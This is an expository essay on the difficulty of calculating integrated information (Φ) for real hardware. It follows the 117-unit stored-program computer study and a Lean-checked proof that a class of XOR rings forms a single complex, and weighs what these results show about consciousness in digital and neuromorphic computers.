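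Marshall and colleagues tried every single-step mapping in the two-unit example. In the larger examples, they stopped once they found a mapping that beat the micro level, and they note that others might do better. With k members and τ time steps, there are 2^(τk) possible sequences, each of which can be mapped to ON or OFF. This gives 2^(2^(τk)) − 2 mappings, excluding the two useless ones that map every sequence to the same state.

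| Members | Time steps | Possible sequences | Possible mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 254 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10^77 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The eight-unit example has two macro units, each with four members over two time steps, so each macro unit has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible mappings.

Building macro units in stages reduces the number of possible mappings. If four units first form two pairs, there are 14 mappings at a single time step for each pair and 14 for combining the two pairs. That makes at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 possibilities, compared with 65,534 for combining all four units at once. Marshall and colleagues expect many systems to have such a hierarchy, but the theory doesn't require one, so an exhaustive search has to consider both ways of combining units.

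Longer time steps are a particular problem for chips. The 6502 ran at about one million clock cycles per second, so if the micro time step is a nanosecond, one clock cycle contains about 1,000 micro steps. In that time, even a single transistor can go through 2^1000, or about 10^301, different sequences of states. The number of possible mappings from those sequences is 2^(2^1000).

The number of ways to group the units also grows quickly. Ten units can form groups in 115,975 ways, or 678,569 if some of them may stay outside as background. Many of these groupings will fail the test for macro units, but identifying them requires calculating φ_s for the groups and for the systems inside them. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, nobody can identify complexes and their units from full knowledge of the micro-level TPM. They say the theory can at most guide the choice of candidates,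 with the help of many assumptions and approximations.

### Borders

Even if we knew that transistors were the right units and a clock cycle the right time step, we would still have to find the complex. Every set of transistors is a candidate, so the 6502 has about 4 × 10^1,056 candidates, the same as the number of rows in its table. If we didn't know the right units, we would also have to consider grouping transistors into larger ones. There are more than 10^8,300 ways to divide all 3,510 transistors into groups. Just one of these divisions, into 1,755 pairs, has about 10^2,011 combinations of single-step mappings.

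The test for strong connectivity would remove many candidates, but many large ones would pass because a processor has feedback throughout. For example, registers supply values to the arithmetic circuits, and the results return to the registers. Each candidate that passes needs its own search for the minimum partition. Even counting only one-way cuts into two parts, the candidate with all 3,510 transistors has about 4 × 10^1056 partitions.

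A complex may also extend beyond the chip, so a candidate can include part of the processor and part of the computer's memory. The 6502 can address 64 kilobytes of memory, or 524,288 bits. If each bit counts as one more unit, the number of candidates rises to about 10^158,883. For a chip with 100 billion transistors, the number of candidates has about 30 billion digits.

### Does every physical system have a Φ?

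Barrett and Mediano (2019) argue in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that the calculation has no correct answer for physical systems in general, although we have assumed so far that it does. They also call the search over grains intractable, but their other objections would apply even with unlimited computing power. They were criticizing IIT 3.0, and IIT 4.0 answers some of their objections better than others.

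One objection is that the earth mover's distance in IIT 3.0 depends on how far apart two states are. For units with more than two levels, we could add up the differences in each unit's level or take only the largest, and nothing in the theory favours either choice. Probability distributions can also be compared in several ways. IIT 4.0 largely removes this problem because it no longer needs a distance between states.

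Albantakis and colleagues also state that only the measure behind intrinsic information has three properties that fit IIT's postulates. It is zero only if the system makes no difference, it rises when the system gains reliable units and falls when it gains pure noise, and it concerns one specific state. The measure is unique only if one accepts these properties, and the cause-side formula isn't strictly an instance of it. The definition of φ_s is also still changing. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* revises it to reflect a tradeoff between having many alternative states and specifying one of them.

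Barrett and Mediano also object that IIT averages evenly over all the states a system could be in. They point out that no such average exists for a quantity without definite limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. IIT 4.0 avoids the problem by assuming a finite number of states, and Marshall and colleagues allow each micro unit only two. This puts a ceiling on φ_s across all grains, because the number of units limits φ_s and a system can't have more macro units than micro units. But IIT assumes that the voltages in a chip can be reduced to a finite number of two-state units, and whether they can is a question for physics.

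Their remaining objection is that IIT assumes the next state depends only on the present one, but a coarse description can break this rule even if the finer one obeys it. Suppose a number goes up or down by one at random at each step, and a unit is ON whenever the number is above some threshold. The unit is more likely to stay ON if the number is far above the threshold, and the unit's past states give some information about how far above it is. Barrett and Mediano argue that a single grain with memory is enough to leave Φ undefined, because IIT 3.0 searches over all grains.

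The new method for macro units gives a partial answer. In the two-unit example, the macro unit is OFF in three states of A and B. It turns ON next with probability 0.25 per cent from one state and 0.3 per cent from the other two. The method averages these probabilities, giving the three states equal weight, so the macro unit has a definite transition probability whatever its history. This works only if the micro-level model is memoryless, and a transistor model of the 6502 that ignores leaking charge is not. Marshall and colleagues also treat the TPM as constant, which they describe as a convenient assumption because under IIT it should change with every update.

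### Ties

Φ can also have several values when options tie at some step. Krohn and Ostwald pointed out in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) that IIT 3.0 leaves Φ undetermined if a mechanism has several equally good causes or effects. Hanson and Walker modified PyPhi in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023) to follow every tied option instead of choosing one.

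In one example, an AND gate and an OR gate each take input from both gates, and both are OFF. For the AND gate as a mechanism, the cause purviews A, B and AB all have a φ of 1/6. IIT 3.0 multiplies this value by the distance of the mechanism's cause and effect distributions from chance. If AB is chosen for both cause and effect, the result is (1/3 + 1/2) × 1/6 = 5/36. If A is chosen for both, it is (1/6 + 1/4) × 1/6 = 5/72, or half as much. Following all such choices through the whole calculation gave 83 possible values of Φ, including zero.

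Hanson and Walker found a unique Φ value for only one of the ten systems they examined, nearly all of them from published papers. Three could have a Φ of either zero or a positive number, so IIT 3.0 didn't determine whether they were conscious. One of these, a three-unit model of the fission yeast cell cycle, had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83, and the published value was 0.09. PyPhi's rule of preferring the largest purview gave a single value for all ten systems, but not for three majority gates, whose tied purviews can be the same size.

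They also argue that ties must become more common as systems grow, but they make a counting error. They distribute n equal portions of probability over n states and count at most n² ways to do so. With n choices for each of n portions, the limit is n^n, which is too large for the argument to work. The examples show that ties matter in small, regular systems, but not how common ties are in large ones.

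IIT 4.0 has more rules for ties, including the one for minimum partitions. When cause or effect states of a system tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the larger integrated information. If overlapping candidates tie for the highest φ_s, they exclude all the tied candidates and take the untied candidate with the next highest φ_s.

This last rule could matter a great deal for chips, which contain thousands of copies of the same few circuits. Suppose that A, B and C are identical units in a row and that AB and BC tie for the highest φ_s. Neither is then a complex, and ABC might be one instead. But no two real transistors are exactly alike. If the link between A and B is stronger by one part in a million, AB alone may have the highest φ_s, which leaves C on its own. A TPM of the real hardware would have to be accurate enough to include that difference before anyone could tell which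 units belong to the complex.

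## What has been calculated for a digital computer?

Nobody has carried out this calculation for a real chip. But IIT's developers have long held that a digital computer would not be conscious in the way we are, whatever program it runs, and their wording has grown firmer. Their main supporting calculation is for an idealised computer of 117 units that simulates a system of four units.

### From a suspicion to a conclusion

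In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) considered a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses. They held that the simulated brain has no causal power of its own, just as a simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine. But they granted that the computer running the simulation is as real as a brain, so it might have a rich cause-effect structure. They wrote only that they "suspect" the computer would break up into many small complexes, because digital circuits have few inputs and outputs.

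That reason is weak as it stands, because each unit in the six-unit ring has a single input and the whole ring is still a complex.

Critics soon repeated the conclusion without the qualification. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says Tononi and Koch believe that even a flawless digital simulation of a brain would experience nothing. Cerullo's *The Problem with Phi* (2015) reports the further claim that an electronic device wired like a brain would be conscious, but an equivalent program on an ordinary computer would not.

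IIT's defenders remained somewhat cautious for longer. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) still says the computer would "likely" break down into many parts, though it adds that this holds whatever software is running. By 2023, Albantakis and colleagues wrote that computers with artificial general intelligence could in principle emulate any human function without experiencing anything, "or at least anything resembling" our experience. Yet they accepted that a full analysis is feasible only for a few idealised units.

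They also argued more generally that, if IIT is right, no behaviour can prove that a system is conscious. For any discrete system with feedback, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and feed-forward systems have a φ_s of zero. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, examined the same consequence as a problem for testing the theory. But the argument doesn't show that the computers people build have a φ_s of zero, because those computers aren't feed-forward. Their memory cells keep their values by feeding them back to themselves, and results return to the registers they came from. Somebody has to analyse such a machine's wiring to find its cause-effect structure.

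### The target and the computer

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) attempted this for a small stored-program computer, which keeps its program in memory. The study was posted in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. A research proposal from the same group, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025), summarises the study and still cites it as a preprint.

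The system to be simulated has four ON/OFF units called P, Q, R and S. They influence one another and follow fixed rules without noise, so each of their 16 joint states leads to exactly one next state. The computer has 117 units, which are also simple ON/OFF elements, and it has five kinds of parts:

- data registers, in which the units P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the present state of the simulation
- program and instruction registers, which hold the target's transition table
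- a multiplexer, a circuit that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on
- buffers, which hold the next state until it is time to use it
- a clock, with frequency dividers that slow its signal down

Suppose that P and R are ON while Q and S are OFF, and that the table gives Q and R ON as the next state. The data registers hold the current state. The multiplexer combines it with the stored table to produce the next state, which goes into the buffers. When the clock allows it, the data registers copy the buffers, and the cycle repeats. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer, and P′, Q′, R′ and S′ don't change until the step is complete. Apart from this difference in speed, the target and the computer go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

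The cause-effect structures of the four target units and the computer have little in common. The four target units form a single complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero, so it isn't a complex. It splits into 24 smaller complexes, each with few distinctions and relations and a Φ of at most 6 ibits.

The group then had the computer simulate a second four-unit system, WXYZ, which follows Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit turns OFF if it and its two neighbours are all ON or all OFF, or if only its left neighbour is ON. Otherwise it turns ON. WXYZ has a very different cause-effect structure from PQRS, but the computer simulating it splits into the same kind of small, simple complexes as before. Marshall and colleagues call this a double dissociation, because PQRS and the computer do the same thing with different structures, while the computer does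 two different things with similar structures.

### The published values

The most precise figures are in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It credits the example to Findlay and colleagues and gives a Φ of 391.25 ibits for PQRS and less than 6 ibits for the computer.

The figure of 391.25 ibits for PQRS is consistent with what the group published in 2025, which was only that Φ is high for a system of this size. It is also within the theory's limits. The φ_d values of a four-unit system can't add up to more than 128 ibits, so at least 263 ibits, or about two thirds of the total, must come from relations. Four units allow up to 32,767 relations, so relations could supply that much. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because the group published the target's transition table and PyPhi needs only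 seconds to minutes for a four-unit system.

The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero, so it has no Φ-structure. It contains 24 complexes, each with a Φ-structure worth at most 6 ibits. Adding these values has no meaning in IIT, because each complex is a separate subject, but even their sum would be at most 144 ibits, well below the value for PQRS.

A Φ of 6 ibits is above zero and not far below the value for the six-unit ring. If IIT is right, the 117-unit computer contains 24 tiny subjects, none of which has anything to do with the simulation as a whole. The 2023 wording about nothing "resembling" our experience is therefore a more accurate summary of the result than "computers are not conscious". Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, reads IIT as implying that some current AI systems are already at least a little conscious. The result for the small computer supports both his reading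 and the official verdict, because it implies some consciousness in the hardware but none that belongs to the program's user-facing behaviour.

### How can anyone analyse 117 units?

PyPhi can handle systems of up to about a dozen units, and the computer has about 1.7 × 10^35 candidate systems. Marshall and colleagues explain that most influences in the computer have to pass through a few central components, or bottlenecks, which allowed "computational shortcuts". They don't list the candidates they evaluated or those they ruled out by argument. We can still work out which parts of the result need a large search.

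Finding φ_s for the whole computer takes almost no computation. In an ordinary design, the clock drives the registers and nothing drives the clock, so a partition that cuts the clock's inputs severs no wires, and φ_s is therefore zero. The same argument rules out every candidate system that combines the clock with other units.

Calculating Φ for the 24 complexes isn't the obstacle either. Complexes can't overlap, so the 24 in the 117-unit computer average fewer than five units each, and systems of that size are easy to unfold exactly.

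Showing that these 24 sets are the complexes is hard, because each must have a higher φ_s than every candidate that overlaps it. Missing wires alone can't rule out every overlapping candidate. The computer has to use its present state to compute the next one, so influence must run in a loop from the data registers through the multiplexer and the buffers and back to the data registers. A candidate made up of this loop can pass the test for strong connectivity.

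Most of the time, the clock holds the data registers fixed, which breaks the loop. If the candidate includes the loop but not the clock, the clock is a background unit, and the calculation of effects keeps background units in their present state. Whatever the buffers contain, they then can't affect the data registers at the next update, so cutting the connection between them makes no difference and φ_s is zero. But when the clock lets the new values through, the loop is complete and this argument fails.

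Bottlenecks can help at those moments. Imagine a candidate of 100 units in two halves, and suppose that only one wire runs from the first half to the second. Cutting it loses at most 1 ibit. A cut in that direction could have severed 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections, so the loss per possible connection is at most 1/2,500. The minimum partition can't lose more than this per connection, and it can sever at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 connections. That gives

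φ_s ≤ 9,900 / 2,500 = 3.96 ibits

This one cut therefore reduces the upper limit on the candidate's φ_s from 9,900 ibits to about 4, however strongly the units within each half affect one another. But two noiseless units that copy each other have a φ_s of only 2 ibits, so the 100-unit candidate might still have a higher φ_s than a small complex like that. To exclude the larger candidate, the researcher has to find a cut that lowers the limit further or calculate the candidate's φ_s more precisely.

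The computer's state matters as well as its wiring. Marshall and colleagues describe the result as robust across system states, but the computer has about 1.7 × 10^35 possible states, so they can't have tested each one. The claim could refer to the states that occur during the simulation. PQRS returns to an earlier state after at most 16 steps, which take the computer at most 128 updates, and 128 states are few enough to test. The claim would need an argument that holds regardless of the state to cover all the others.

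### Coarser grains

A functionalist could reply to the result for single units that P′, Q′, R′ and S′, observed only once every eight updates, follow exactly the same transition table as P, Q, R and S. If these four units could count as the units of a complex, with eight updates as one time step, they would have the same cause-effect structure as P, Q, R and S, and a Φ of 391.25.

Under IIT's rules, the computer can't be described as four macro units. Over eight updates, P′ affects Q′ only through the multiplexer, with the help of the program registers and the clock, and the four-unit description works only by leaving these components out. They would have to be divided among the four macro units, but all four use the same multiplexer, and macro units can't share members. A register joined to a one-way chain of gates also isn't integrated enough to count as a macro unit.

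Marshall and colleagues give two similar reasons why the computer doesn't reproduce the target's structure at any macro grain: its intrinsic units don't correspond to the parts that matter for its function, and its bottlenecks prevent it from forming a complex with a high Φ. They refer to *Intrinsic units* for the details.

The result at coarser grains therefore depends more on those rules than on calculation. An exhaustive search was impossible, since even two units observed over eight updates have about 10^19,728 possible mappings. A critic who thinks that the four registers are the right units won't be persuaded by a rule that excludes them, unless there are independent grounds for the rule. The ground offered in IIT is that a whole that exists in its own right can't consist of parts that don't. How convincing this is depends on how far one already accepts the theory's postulates.

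It is easier to show that the computer doesn't have the same experience as PQRS than to show that it has no rich experience at all. The first conclusion requires showing only that no permitted grain gives the same structure. The second requires ruling out every large complex at every permitted grain, including complexes unrelated to the simulation. The mismatch between units and function is relevant only to the first conclusion, while the bottlenecks are relevant to the second.

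### What was calculated, argued and extrapolated

The table sets out how each claim is supported in the account by Marshall and colleagues.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| PQRS is a single complex with a high Φ | Calculation; an exhaustive search is feasible |
| The whole 117-unit computer has a φ_s of zero | Calculation; one cut that makes no difference is enough |
| It splits into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of 6 ibits or less | Calculation, with shortcuts to exclude most candidates |
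| No coarser grain reproduces the structure of PQRS | Argument from the rules for macro units and from bottlenecks |
| The program makes no important difference | Calculation for two targets; extrapolation to others |
| Larger computers of this type also split into small complexes | Extrapolation from the architecture |
| Standard digital computers are not conscious | Extrapolation to machines with other wiring |

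The claim about programs is the best supported of the last three. There are 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19, noiseless systems of four units, and the group analysed the computer simulating two of them. But a new program changes only the contents of the registers, not the wiring, so an argument based on wiring alone applies to any program. An argument that uses the computer's state, like the one about the clock holding the registers fixed, also applies to any program if it depends on the clock's state and not the program's.

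Marshall and colleagues then extrapolate much further. They write that the computer could in principle be extended to any size and simulate any system with arbitrary precision, while the features that break it up would remain. They don't present a theorem about a family of computers that grows in a defined way, or a calculation for a second, larger computer to test whether the number and size of the complexes behave as they expect.

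The 117-unit design is also an awkward starting point for this step, because it simulates its target from a stored transition table. A complete table for four noiseless units has 16 rows of four entries each, or 64 bits. For 302 units, the number of neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*, the table would have about 2.5 × 10^93 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real computer could store that table, so a computer simulating the worm's nervous system would instead calculate each neuron's next state from a compact rule, using arithmetic circuits and writing intermediate results to memory.

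Such a machine has a different wiring diagram, and the result depends on the wiring. It may well have the same kind of bottleneck, since a simple processor also sends everything through a few shared circuits. In that case, adding memory would add more small complexes without making any of them larger, as the group expects. This is plausible for a machine with one processor and a large memory, but less clear for the chips that run current AI systems, which have thousands of arithmetic circuits working at the same time.

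Findlay and colleagues are more careful than later summaries of their work. They write that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and "possibly" even the neurons in our brain, without replicating our experience. A November 2025 summary concludes that standard digital architectures don't support a complex with a high Φ "and therefore do not give rise to consciousness", yet its introduction states that it remains to be studied whether computers and AI can be conscious because of what they are, as opposed to what they do. The study supports the cautious version. Its single example is enough to show that systems can do the same thing without having the same structure, but not to show what every digital computer is like.

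### Objections to the model

The 117 units are idealised logical elements, whereas a physical computer consists of transistors. This matters most for the exact zeros, which the weak electrical influences in a real chip could turn into small positive values. These might not be negligible, because a system with a small φ_s at the finest grain can have a larger one at a coarser grain, as the two-unit example from *Intrinsic units* did. Nobody has checked whether something similar happens with transistors.

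The absence of noise is a problem under the revised theory. Findlay and colleagues did their calculation before the 2025 revision of φ_s, which gives weight to the range of alternative states open to a system. Marshall and colleagues now call indeterminism essential for having such a range, but PQRS is deterministic, since each state leads to exactly one other. The value of 391.25 ibits was calculated under the older definition, and the contrast between target and computer would have to be recalculated under the new one. The group plans a comparison with noise in both systems, but with a neuromorphic computer.

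Functionalists can also object that the two systems are equivalent only in their output. Chandaria and colleagues point out that PQRS and the computer use different algorithms. In PQRS, four parts determine one another's next states, whereas the computer reads the next state from a table. Many functionalists care about how a system arrives at its output. They never thought that a lookup table would be conscious merely because its answers are right, so the example refutes a view they don't hold.

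The reply is that a better program wouldn't help. Findlay and colleagues could replace the table with a program that updates four simulated units one by one, following the same steps as PQRS, but IIT would still be applied only to the physical registers and gates. This fairly describes what IIT implies, but the disagreement is then no longer about the calculation. Functionalists think the organisation of the running program counts, whereas IIT's proponents think only the organisation of the hardware does. No value of Φ can settle this, because both sides can accept the value and still disagree about its significance.

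### Other kinds of hardware

Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to classical von Neumann architectures, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a memory. They leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel wiring of nervous systems, or quantum computers could support a large complex. Others had long treated it as settled that the right neuromorphic hardware would be conscious. In 2015 Cerullo reported the claim that a device with the connectivity and dynamics of a brain would be conscious, and *What we are is more than what we do* makes the same claim for a silicon brain that meets all of IIT's postulates. If IIT is true, a silicon brain that meets the postulates is conscious by definition, but this does not show whether any actual neuromorphic chip meets them. In November 2025, the calculations that might answer that question had only been proposed.

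The group plans to model a neuromorphic computer, program it to simulate a small target, find the computer's complexes and compare their structures with the target's. They mention BrainScaleS, a European neuromorphic platform, as a possible way to run such simulations. They see three possible outcomes: the computer might have no significant structure, a rich one unrelated to what it is simulating, or a rich one that resembles the target's. The second would be the strangest, because the chip would have an experience of its own that didn't match the mind it was simulating.

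Comparing two structures is also difficult to compute. The result shouldn't depend on how the units are labeled, so the researcher has to try every way of matching the units of one system to those of the other and keep the best match. There are 24 ways to match four units, but about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match 20.

For quantum computers, the proposal cites initial work by Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023) on the integrated information of a quantum mechanism. A mechanism is much smaller than a processor, and the proposal describes quantum computing architectures as a later extension.

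According to Marshall and colleagues, neuromorphic chips lack the bottlenecks that both prevent a high Φ and make the calculation manageable. This makes the chips more interesting but harder to analyse, since they require the full calculation. The evidence is therefore biased towards architectures that were likely to have a low Φ from the start, because the methods that let researchers analyse more than a hundred units don't work on any architecture that might have a high Φ.

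They propose to get around this by estimating φ_s from a sample of states and partitions, attaching confidence intervals, and testing statistically whether φ_s is zero. They would measure the error on networks small enough for exact calculation and extrapolate it to larger ones. This could go wrong for the 117-unit computer. Suppose that exactly one of its roughly 1.7 × 10^35 one-way cuts into two parts made no difference. A random sample of a billion cuts would have about a 6 in 10^27 chance of including it, so an unintegrated system would almost certainly appear integrated. Anyone who looked at the wiring diagram could find the cut immediately. The group also intends to use the network's structure to choose which partitions to test, which seems the more promising idea for hardware with a known wiring diagram.

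## Can a proof replace the calculation?

Findlay and colleagues expect larger computers of the same type to split into small complexes too, but they analysed only one size. Calculating a second or third size would help only a little, because the value for one system doesn't determine the value for the next. A theorem that leaves the number of units as a variable could cover every size. It could also rule out a candidate complex without exact values, by showing that some overlapping candidate has a higher φ_s.

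### Upper and lower bounds

A single cut is enough to put an upper limit on φ_s. The minimum partition has the lowest loss per connection it could sever, and no partition of a candidate S with |S| units can sever more than |S|(|S| − 1) connections. For any partition θ, therefore,

φ_s(S) ≤ |S|(|S| − 1) × (loss from θ) / (number of connections θ could sever)

This inequality gave the limit of about 4 ibits for the imagined 100-unit candidate with one wire between its halves. A lucky guess at θ works as well as a systematic search, and anyone can check the result by calculating the loss from that one cut.

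A lower limit on φ_s is much harder to prove. Finding one partition that loses a lot is not enough, because another may lose less. A proof that φ_s is at least 4 ibits must show that no partition losing less than 4 ibits can be the minimum partition. An eight-unit candidate has 510,313 partitions, and a theorem about all sizes has to cover every partition at every size.

This asymmetry makes it easier to prove that a large system isn't a complex. But proving that a whole chip fragments takes more than one good cut.

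### What a proof of fragmentation needs

The proof must show that every large candidate on the chip has a lower φ_s than some smaller candidate that overlaps it. PyPhi can calculate φ_s exactly for the smaller candidates. For the large ones, the proof needs a rule that finds, in any large set of units, a cut that loses very little integrated information.

How little a cut must lose to rule out a candidate depends on the φ_s of the competing systems. A one-way cut that divides n units into equal halves could sever n²/4 connections, so each ibit it loses raises the upper bound on φ_s by 4(n − 1)/n ibits, or nearly 4 when n is large. Two noiseless units that copy each other have a φ_s of 2 ibits. To guarantee that a large candidate has a lower φ_s than such a pair, the cut can lose only about half an ibit, and severing even a single wire between the halves may lose more than that.

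The smaller candidate should also be a complex. The search for complexes sets each winner aside and starts again with the remaining units. Suppose X loses only to Y, and Y loses to Z, which shares no units with X. Once the search has set Z aside, Y is no longer available, so X may win.

The proof must then show that the winning complexes have a low Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write that the small complexes in fragmented systems "will necessarily have very low values of Φ". These values are low compared with those they expect for large complexes, but their upper bounds don't guarantee that Φ is low in absolute terms. The table shows the sums of their general bounds for distinctions and relations alongside values from networks already described.

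| Units in the complex | Upper bound on Φ (ibits) | A calculated Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | – |
| 3 | about 1,300 | 21.01 (coin counter) |
| 4 | about 560,000 | 391.25 (PQRS) |
| 5 | about 55 billion | 22.26 (five-unit network) |
| 6 | about 3.4 × 10^20 | 11,452 (six-unit lattice) |

No system with more than one unit can reach these bounds, and a tighter general bound would help. But the calculated values show that a system's size isn't a reliable guide to its Φ. The 24 complexes in the 117-unit computer average fewer than five units, while PQRS, with four units, has a Φ of 391.25. The limit of 6 ibits for the computer's complexes therefore couldn't be inferred from their size alone and had to be calculated.

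On a real chip, this might be manageable if the complexes were very small. Chips repeat the same few circuits many times, so one calculation for each type of circuit in each of its states could cover millions of copies. It would become unmanageable if some complexes had more than about a dozen units.

### A ring that stays whole

In October 2026, Mayeux proved the opposite of fragmentation for an infinite family of systems. Each is a ring of N ON/OFF units, where N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3. At every step, a unit reads itself and the next two units clockwise, and turns ON if an odd number of the three are ON (the three-input exclusive-or rule).

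Mayeux proved that the whole ring is a complex in every state. Its φ_s is at least 4 ibits, while every smaller set of its units has a φ_s below 4 ibits. He also proved a lower bound on Φ for the state in which all units are ON. Every unit then has three ON inputs, so the ring stays in that state.

Ring sizes that are multiples of 3 are a problem because two different states can lead to the same next state. In a ring of nine, if the pattern ON, ON, OFF repeats three times, every unit has two ON inputs and turns OFF. But a ring that is already all OFF also stays all OFF, so the present state doesn't determine the previous one. At other sizes, each state has exactly one predecessor, and in the all-ON state the cause side then gives the same values as the effect side.

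The exclusive-or rule also makes the loss from a cut easy to calculate. If noise replaces one of a unit's inputs, the unit becomes equally likely to be ON or OFF, whatever its other inputs are. Its probability of being in the right state drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Replacing a second input adds no further loss. In the all-ON state, the loss in ibits from any cut is therefore the number of units that lose at least one input, which Mayeux calls damaged units.

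For N = 8, the proof that φ_s is at least 4 reduces to three comparisons. Mayeux calculates how many connections a cut could sever if it damages only one, two or three units. He compares these cases with a cut that divides the units into three arcs of two, three and three.

| Units damaged | Most connections the cut could sever | Least loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.125 |
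| 3 | 26 | 0.115 |
| 4 (the three-arc cut) | 36 | 0.111 |

There are 42 possible connections between the three arcs. The cut keeps the six that run to the two-unit arc from the arc it takes input from, and severs the other 36. Both units in the two-unit arc keep all their inputs, but the last two units in each three-unit arc lose some, so four units are damaged. The ratio of damaged units to severed connections is 4/36, or 0.111. Since this is below the other ratios, no cut that damages three units or fewer can be the minimum partition, and φ_s must be at least 4. The same cut gives φ_s an upper limit of 56 × 4/36, or 6.2 ibits. The loss in this state is always a whole number, so φ_s is 4, 5 or 6.

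The argument holds by only a small margin. With seven units, the same formulas would give equal ratios for three and four damaged units, and the argument would fail.

For the parts of the ring, Mayeux needs only upper bounds, and one rule for choosing a cut covers them all. Take any set of units that leaves at least one out. Starting just before a gap, go backwards until you have about half the set, and cut the inputs to that half. In the complete ring, a cut like this would damage the last two units of an arc, because each unit reads two places ahead. But the missing unit was the only outside input of the second-to-last unit, so now at most one unit is damaged. A set of k units therefore satisfies

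φ_s ≤ 4k / (k + 1)

which is always below 4. Any seven of the eight units have at most 3.5 ibits. A proof that a chip fragments would need a similar rule, one that finds a cheap cut in any large set of units without listing the sets.

### A few hundred distinctions and an enormous Φ

The ring has very few distinctions. Mayeux proved that every unbroken arc of three or more units is a distinction. When he tested all the mechanisms in rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units, he found no others. The counts were 41, 71, 89 and 131, which match the formula N(N − 3) + 1. He argues that the formula should hold at every size but hasn't formally proved it.

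Long arcs overlap a great deal, however, and that is enough to produce a vast number of relations. In a ring of 20, the proof uses 81 arcs that all pass through one unit, each reaching up to nine units to either side. Every set of two or more of these arcs is a relation, because they share that unit in the ON state. To keep the formula simple, Mayeux replaces the exponent 81 with N²/8, which is 50 here, and gives each relation a very low minimum value. With N²/8 rounded down, the bound is

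Φ ≥ 2^(N²/8) × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

| Units | Possible mechanisms | Distinctions (by the unproved formula) | Proved lower bound on Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,191 | 131 | 8.8 |
| 20 | about a million | 341 | 2.6 × 10^7 |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 1,481 | 1.8 × 10^46 |

Up to 11 units the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, but only because it is so crude. Mayeux also reports the φ_d of each type of arc and the number of units in its cause and effect. Putting these values into the closed formula for relations gives a Φ of about 14 billion ibits for the ring of eight. That figure depends on evaluation as well as proof, but it is far above the 11,452 ibits of the rich six-unit network.

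The number of distinctions in the ring grows only with the square of N, so the ring falls far short of the general upper bound as N increases. Mayeux had expected Φ to grow doubly exponentially and began a long formal proof of this, but the expectation was false. Still, he believes the ring is the first family of systems of growing size for which anyone has proved a lower bound on Φ, and the first proved to satisfy all the theory's postulates, including the requirement that a complex have more integrated information than every overlapping candidate.

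φ_s behaves quite differently. The three-arc cut keeps it below 7.2 ibits in the all-ON state, however many units the ring has. From 8 units to 40, Φ rises by dozens of orders of magnitude while φ_s stays between 4 and 7. So a system can win the competition by a small margin and still have an astronomically large structure. For hardware, this means that a modest upper limit on the φ_s of a large candidate gives no assurance of a low Φ. The candidate has to lose.

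### What Lean checks

Mayeux wrote the theorems in Lean, a proof assistant. Its users write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The proofs for the ring rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and don't use "sorry", the placeholder for an unfinished proof.

Language-model assistants wrote the formal proofs, working from statements that Mayeux had fixed in advance. The kernel applies the same test whoever wrote a proof, and it exposed several plausible but false lemmas, including one with an eight-unit counterexample. This checking is valuable because the proof that the ring is a complex takes about 7,200 lines, mostly routine cases that a human referee could easily misjudge.

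Lean can't check whether the formal definitions match the published theory. Mayeux put the definitions of IIT 4.0 in a separate library of about 7,300 lines, which the proofs about the ring import unchanged. This prevents him from adjusting a definition to suit the ring, but somebody still has to compare the library with the theory. The library also has to settle matters that the theory leaves open. For example, it follows the 2023 paper in averaging over the earlier states of background units. When purviews tie, it defines Φ as the highest value that any choice among them allows, but the lower bound for the ring holds for every choice.

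Lean also does not check the surrounding prose. Mayeux writes that the φ_s of the whole ring is greater than 4, but his argument proves only that it is at least 4. The ring is a complex either way, because the φ_s of each of its parts is strictly below 4. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), which is on another subject, includes an appendix on differences between its text and its Lean code. For instance, the measure of information defined in the code returns zero where the true value would be infinite, and the appendix cites a lemma showing that this never happens in the cases the paper uses.

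The theorem also assumes one version of IIT. Like PQRS, the ring has no noise, so someone would have to compare the ring with its parts again under the 2025 revision of φ_s. No proof assistant can establish that a system with a large Φ has an experience.

### Aaronson's grid

In 2014, Aaronson objected to that last step, from a large Φ to an experience. His matrix system, described earlier, only evaluates a polynomial, an operation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors. Yet he argued that with about 10^14 variables, its Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. He accepted that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness but denied that it could be sufficient.

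He also anticipated the objection that real circuits are sparser than his matrix, since each gate is connected to only a few others. He pointed out that low-density parity-check codes, a type of error-correcting code, have the same global integration even though each output depends on only a few inputs.

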